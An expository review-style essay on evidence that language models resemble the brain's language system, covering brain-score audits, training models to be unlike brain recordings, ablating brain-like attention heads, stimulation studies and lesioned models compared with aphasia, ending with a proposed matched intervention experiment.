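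A shared order is a stronger finding than a single brain score because it rules out models that contain the right information but develop it in the wrong sequence. But the correlation doesn't depend on the size of the delays. It would be just as high whether the deepest layer peaked 50 or 500 milliseconds after the shallowest, provided the other layers were evenly spaced between them. Many mechanisms could also produce the same order. Deeper layers combine a word with more of the text around it, and later brain responses may do so too. When Raugel and colleagues gave one model single words without context, the correlation fell to 0.19. That fits a simple account in which both systems start with the word and add context, perhaps by different steps.

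The matching order in time doesn't seem to correspond to a clear order across the brain. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared models with recordings from speakers of Mandarin, English and French. The models predicted responses in similar regions in all three languages, but using deeper layers barely changed where the predictions worked. Contextual features added some information but had no broad advantage over fixed word vectors across the brain. These findings are compatible with Raugel and colleagues', because one region may represent a word first by itself and later in context.

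### An audit with 146 comparisons

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set much stricter conditions using four tests, together called L-PACT. In the first, a model must predict new recordings better than a simple baseline and better than every model in an altered set, such as one with its activity shifted in time or computed from shuffled words. In the second, it must match different parts of a brain in the same proportions as another brain does. The third removes one kind of information from the model, such as where phrases end, and checks whether predictions get worse mainly where that information should matter. The last compares the model's score with how well brain recordings predict one another.

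Jia ran 146 comparisons on three sets of recordings, and no model passed any of the four tests. Looser rules would have produced many apparent successes. For example, 196 of 414 prediction results beat the simple baseline, but all of them lost to at least one altered model.

This is weaker evidence against language models than it seems. Only 35 of the 414 prediction results correlated positively with the recordings, although many other studies get positive scores from similar models, so the data processing may have hidden a real signal. The first test also compares the model with the best of eight kinds of control, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be high by luck. Some controls keep much of the information being tested, since a shuffled sentence still contains the same words. Jia acknowledges that the controls may absorb real signals about language.

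To check that success was possible, Jia put brain recordings in the model's place. The recordings passed the second test on all nine measures in one dataset, but in another, recordings from other people passed on none, so failure on that dataset is weak evidence about a language model. The models were also small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, applied less demanding checks and found that correlations between models and fMRI persisted with fewer dimensions and with a different similarity measure. Together, these results suggest that the correlations are real, at least in some data, but that no current model meets a demanding standard of similarity to the language system.

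### Training a model to be unlike the brain

None of this shows whether the activity that matches the brain does anything useful inside a model. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), Mariya Toneva argues that researchers should treat language models somewhat as biologists treat laboratory animals, by changing them and observing what happens. She and Gabriele Merlin had done this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), which tests whether a model depends on its brain-like activity.

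Researchers started with three small models, BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, and fMRI recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or transcripts of spoken stories. They added an extra output to each model and trained it to predict the recordings, but reversed the training signal that it passed back to the rest of the model. While the output was trained to predict brain activity, the rest of the model was therefore trained to remove the information needed for those predictions. Ordinary training on the same text, done at the same time, preserved the model's ability to predict words.

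This procedure might damage a model for reasons unrelated to the brain. Merlin and Toneva therefore trained control models the same way, but with the brain images in the wrong order so that they no longer matched the text. They compared a model with its control only if the model predicted brain activity significantly worse than the control did and the two predicted words about equally well.

Across more than 200 datasets on grammar, meaning and other aspects of language, the models trained to be unlike the brain did worse than the controls overall. The difference, averaged over all the models, was not significant for any single area of language. For GPT-2, the difference narrowly missed significance for *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent for the other stories, where the training had removed less of the match with the brain. Models trained to predict the brain better did better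 than the controls, but not always better than the original models.

The experiment gives good evidence that brain recordings and language tasks draw on some of the same information in a model. It doesn't show that the model needs to process language as the brain does. Recordings of someone reading reflect the grammar and meaning of the text, so a model that must hide everything related to those recordings will probably hide some grammar and meaning too. This would happen even if the brain and the model worked out that information by different methods. The tests also used probes, which can't show whether the model itself uses the information. The main score counted how often one model significantly beat the other, which doesn't show how much ability the models lost.

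### Removing the most brain-like attention heads

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (2026), Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues tested individual components of language models. Their task was a puzzle that didn't require understanding sentences. People saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth, in this case B, while the researchers recorded their eye movements and EEG. Language models did the same puzzle with words or symbols in place of the icons.

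The researchers used representational similarity analysis to score each attention head by how closely its responses to the eight kinds of pattern resembled the EEG from the front of the scalp. They gave each head a second score, using activation patching to estimate how much it contributed to the right answer. The two scores were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.017 across 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

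They then removed heads in order, starting with the highest-scoring, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the largest extra loss for each order, averaged over the models.

| Order of removal | Largest loss beyond random removal, in percentage points | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Causal effect on the answer | 42.6 | 12.5% |
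| Representation of the abstract pattern | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Similarity to the EEG | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Attention to the odd symbol out | 0.3 at most | Any share tested |

The gap between 42.6 and 12.8 partly results from the design. Removing heads that the researchers chose for their effect on the answer should do a lot of damage, so 42.6 is better treated as a rough upper limit than as a fair comparison. The comparison with random heads is more informative. Removing the most brain-like heads did more harm than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models, so those heads do contribute, but similarity to the EEG was a poor guide to which heads mattered most.

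The last row of the table is a clearer warning, because it shows that a model can attend to the same thing as a person without making much use of it. Heads that attend to the odd symbol out resembled people in all 17 models, because people look at that symbol too. Yet removing 800 such heads from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama lowered its accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically took it below 50%. In most of the patterns the odd symbol is also the answer, so it's unclear whether people look at it because it is unusual or because they have solved the puzzle, but the warning applies in both cases.

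Merlin and Toneva's results are compatible with those of Pinier and colleagues. Suppose 30 of a model's heads carry information about whether the subject of a sentence is singular. If brain activity also reflects this information, training the model to be unlike the brain will tend to remove it from the model's final activity, whichever heads it came from, and its grammar will get worse. Removing only the five most brain-like heads leaves 25 others that still carry the information. The remaining heads may also compensate, as they often do after an ablation. So brain-like information can be useful to a model even if the most brain-like heads are not the ones it depends on most.

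The two experiments also used different brain data and tested different abilities. Merlin and Toneva used fMRI from language areas and tested knowledge of language. Pinier and colleagues used one average EEG signal, which gave only 28 comparisons between patterns, and their task was a puzzle. A fairer test of whether the results disagree would repeat the removal of heads with recordings of people reading and language tasks for the model.

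### Sentences that drive or suppress the language network

Researchers can change what a person reads and check whether a model predicted the effect on the brain. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, used this approach for language, as Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo had for vision. They measured fMRI responses to 1,000 varied sentences and fitted an encoding model to predict those responses from a GPT model's activity. They then used the encoding model to choose new sentences that it predicted would produce very strong or very weak responses, and showed them to people whose data had not been used in the fitting. The chosen sentences strongly drove or suppressed activity in the language areas.

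This result is harder to dismiss than a score on held-out data, because the model had to find sentences that would produce extreme responses, and the effect had to carry over to new people. A model that relied only on closeness in time could not have chosen the sentences. But the model predicted only the strength of the response. Much of the difference between the chosen sentences was in how well formed they were and in their surprisal, a measure of how improbable the words are (−log p for a word to which a model gives probability p). Any system that tracks these two properties might choose similar sentences, whatever steps it uses to compute them.

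The two properties suggest a better experiment, in which researchers could look for sentences that two language models predict will affect the brain in opposite ways. Golan and colleagues took the same approach with human judgements. Even this experiment wouldn't show what the language areas do with a sentence, because the experimenters would change only the input.

### Interfering with human language areas

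Surgeons sometimes change activity in the language areas directly. When they remove a tumour or epileptic tissue nearby, they may wake the patient during the operation and give them a task, such as naming pictures, while a small current passes through one spot on the brain's surface. If the patient repeatedly falls silent or says the wrong word when the current is on, the surgeon tries to spare that spot. This evidence, together with the effects of strokes, leaves little doubt that people need these areas for language. Schrimpf and colleagues start from the premise that language depends causally on a network in the frontal and temporal lobes, mainly on the left.

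Electrical stimulation during brain surgery can show that an area is necessary for a task, but not how the area works. A current that stops someone from saying "cat" may have disrupted their recognition of the picture, their memory of the word, their choice of its sounds or the movements of their mouth. Surgeons use several tasks to tell these apart. The necessary areas also differ between patients, and the electrode covers many kinds of cells.

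Recordings from single neurons can show finer detail. In 2024, Mohsen Jamali and colleagues reported that some neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of surgical patients responded selectively to words with particular kinds of meaning, and that a neuron's response to a word depended on the sentence around it. Contextual language models also represent a word differently in different sentences, so the finding fits these models better than models that give each word a fixed vector. But the recordings don't show how a person's understanding would change if these neurons stopped firing.

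### Aphasia in people and in damaged models

Aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, provides more causal evidence. It most often follows a stroke and takes several forms. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out much of the grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense and have trouble understanding others. Several research groups have damaged language models to see whether similar symptoms appear.

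*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) identified components linked to each of these two forms of aphasia, then disrupted more and more of them and scored the results with parts of a clinical test. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared damage to different types of component and found that damaging attention produced different symptoms from damaging the feed-forward parts. The paper does not claim that models have aphasia in the clinical sense.

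*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) makes the closest comparison with patients. It compares the errors of a large group of stroke survivors with those of a model that accepts images on the same picture-naming task. Different kinds of damage to the model produced different kinds of error, and some reproduced the complete error profile of an individual survivor. The main mismatch was in formal paraphasias, in which a person says a real word that sounds like the right one, such as "hat" for "cat". The model made these errors far less often than the patients most prone to them. This may be because a system trained on text and images has little need to represent how words sound.

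Matching a person's errors is weaker evidence that a model works like the brain if researchers can try many kinds of damage until one fits. With enough options, a system that works quite differently might also produce the right proportions of silence, wrong words and nonsense. The rare formal paraphasias are useful because the search did not fully reproduce them, so the two systems probably differ.

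*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows that such matches can be specific to one task. It describes 54 "lesions", each a set of attention heads whose removal impaired a model's performance on one narrative task in a chosen way, such as making its account of Cinderella read like that of someone with aphasia. Only one of the 54 had its intended effect on a second narrative task, whereas aphasia usually persists when a person changes topic.

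The lesions were also easy to undo. For 53 of them, restoring the heads' normal output while the model read the prompt removed the symptoms, even though the heads stayed disabled while it wrote its answer. In the median lesion, 83% of the disabled heads were each enough to remove the symptoms when restored alone. The symptoms therefore depended on a particular combination of missing heads. They also arose mostly from how the model processed its instructions, which looks more like the effect of a disrupted prompt than of a damaged language system.

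### The matched test that is still missing

Researchers have intervened in language models and doctors in brains, but no experiment has made the same intervention in both. Researchers would have to decide in advance which part of the model corresponds to which part of the brain, because otherwise they could search for damage that gives the result they want.

Researchers could make this comparison in a patient who already has electrodes in place before surgery. The patient would first listen to stories while the researchers found the model components whose activity best matched the signal at each electrode. The patient and the model would then complete the same sentences. On a random half of the trials, the researchers would pass a current through one electrode and disrupt the matching components in the model. If those components play the same role as the tissue at that electrode, the disruption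 should make the model fail on the same sentences as the patient and make similar errors.

The researchers would also need to disrupt components that match the electrode poorly but affect the model's overall accuracy just as much. If this produced the same errors, the match with the brain would not have helped predict them. The researchers could score the results using error consistency, which corrects for how often two observers would fail together by chance. Another patient with an electrode in a comparable place would provide a realistic standard, since two people's brains won't respond identically either.

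Electrical stimulation experiments are hard to run because patients can do only a limited number of trials and doctors place the electrodes where treatment requires them. A current may excite some cells and disrupt others, so setting a model component to zero imitates its effect poorly. Researchers could first measure how the current changes activity at the other electrodes, then look for a change in the model that has the same effect on the matching components.

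Stroke survivors could take part in a less precise version of this test. Researchers would pair brain regions with model components using recordings from healthy people, then use a scan of each survivor's injury to decide which components to damage. They would have to record the model's predicted errors before seeing the survivor's. This would test the pairing on far more people than surgery could, though months of recovery may have changed how the survivors' brains process language.
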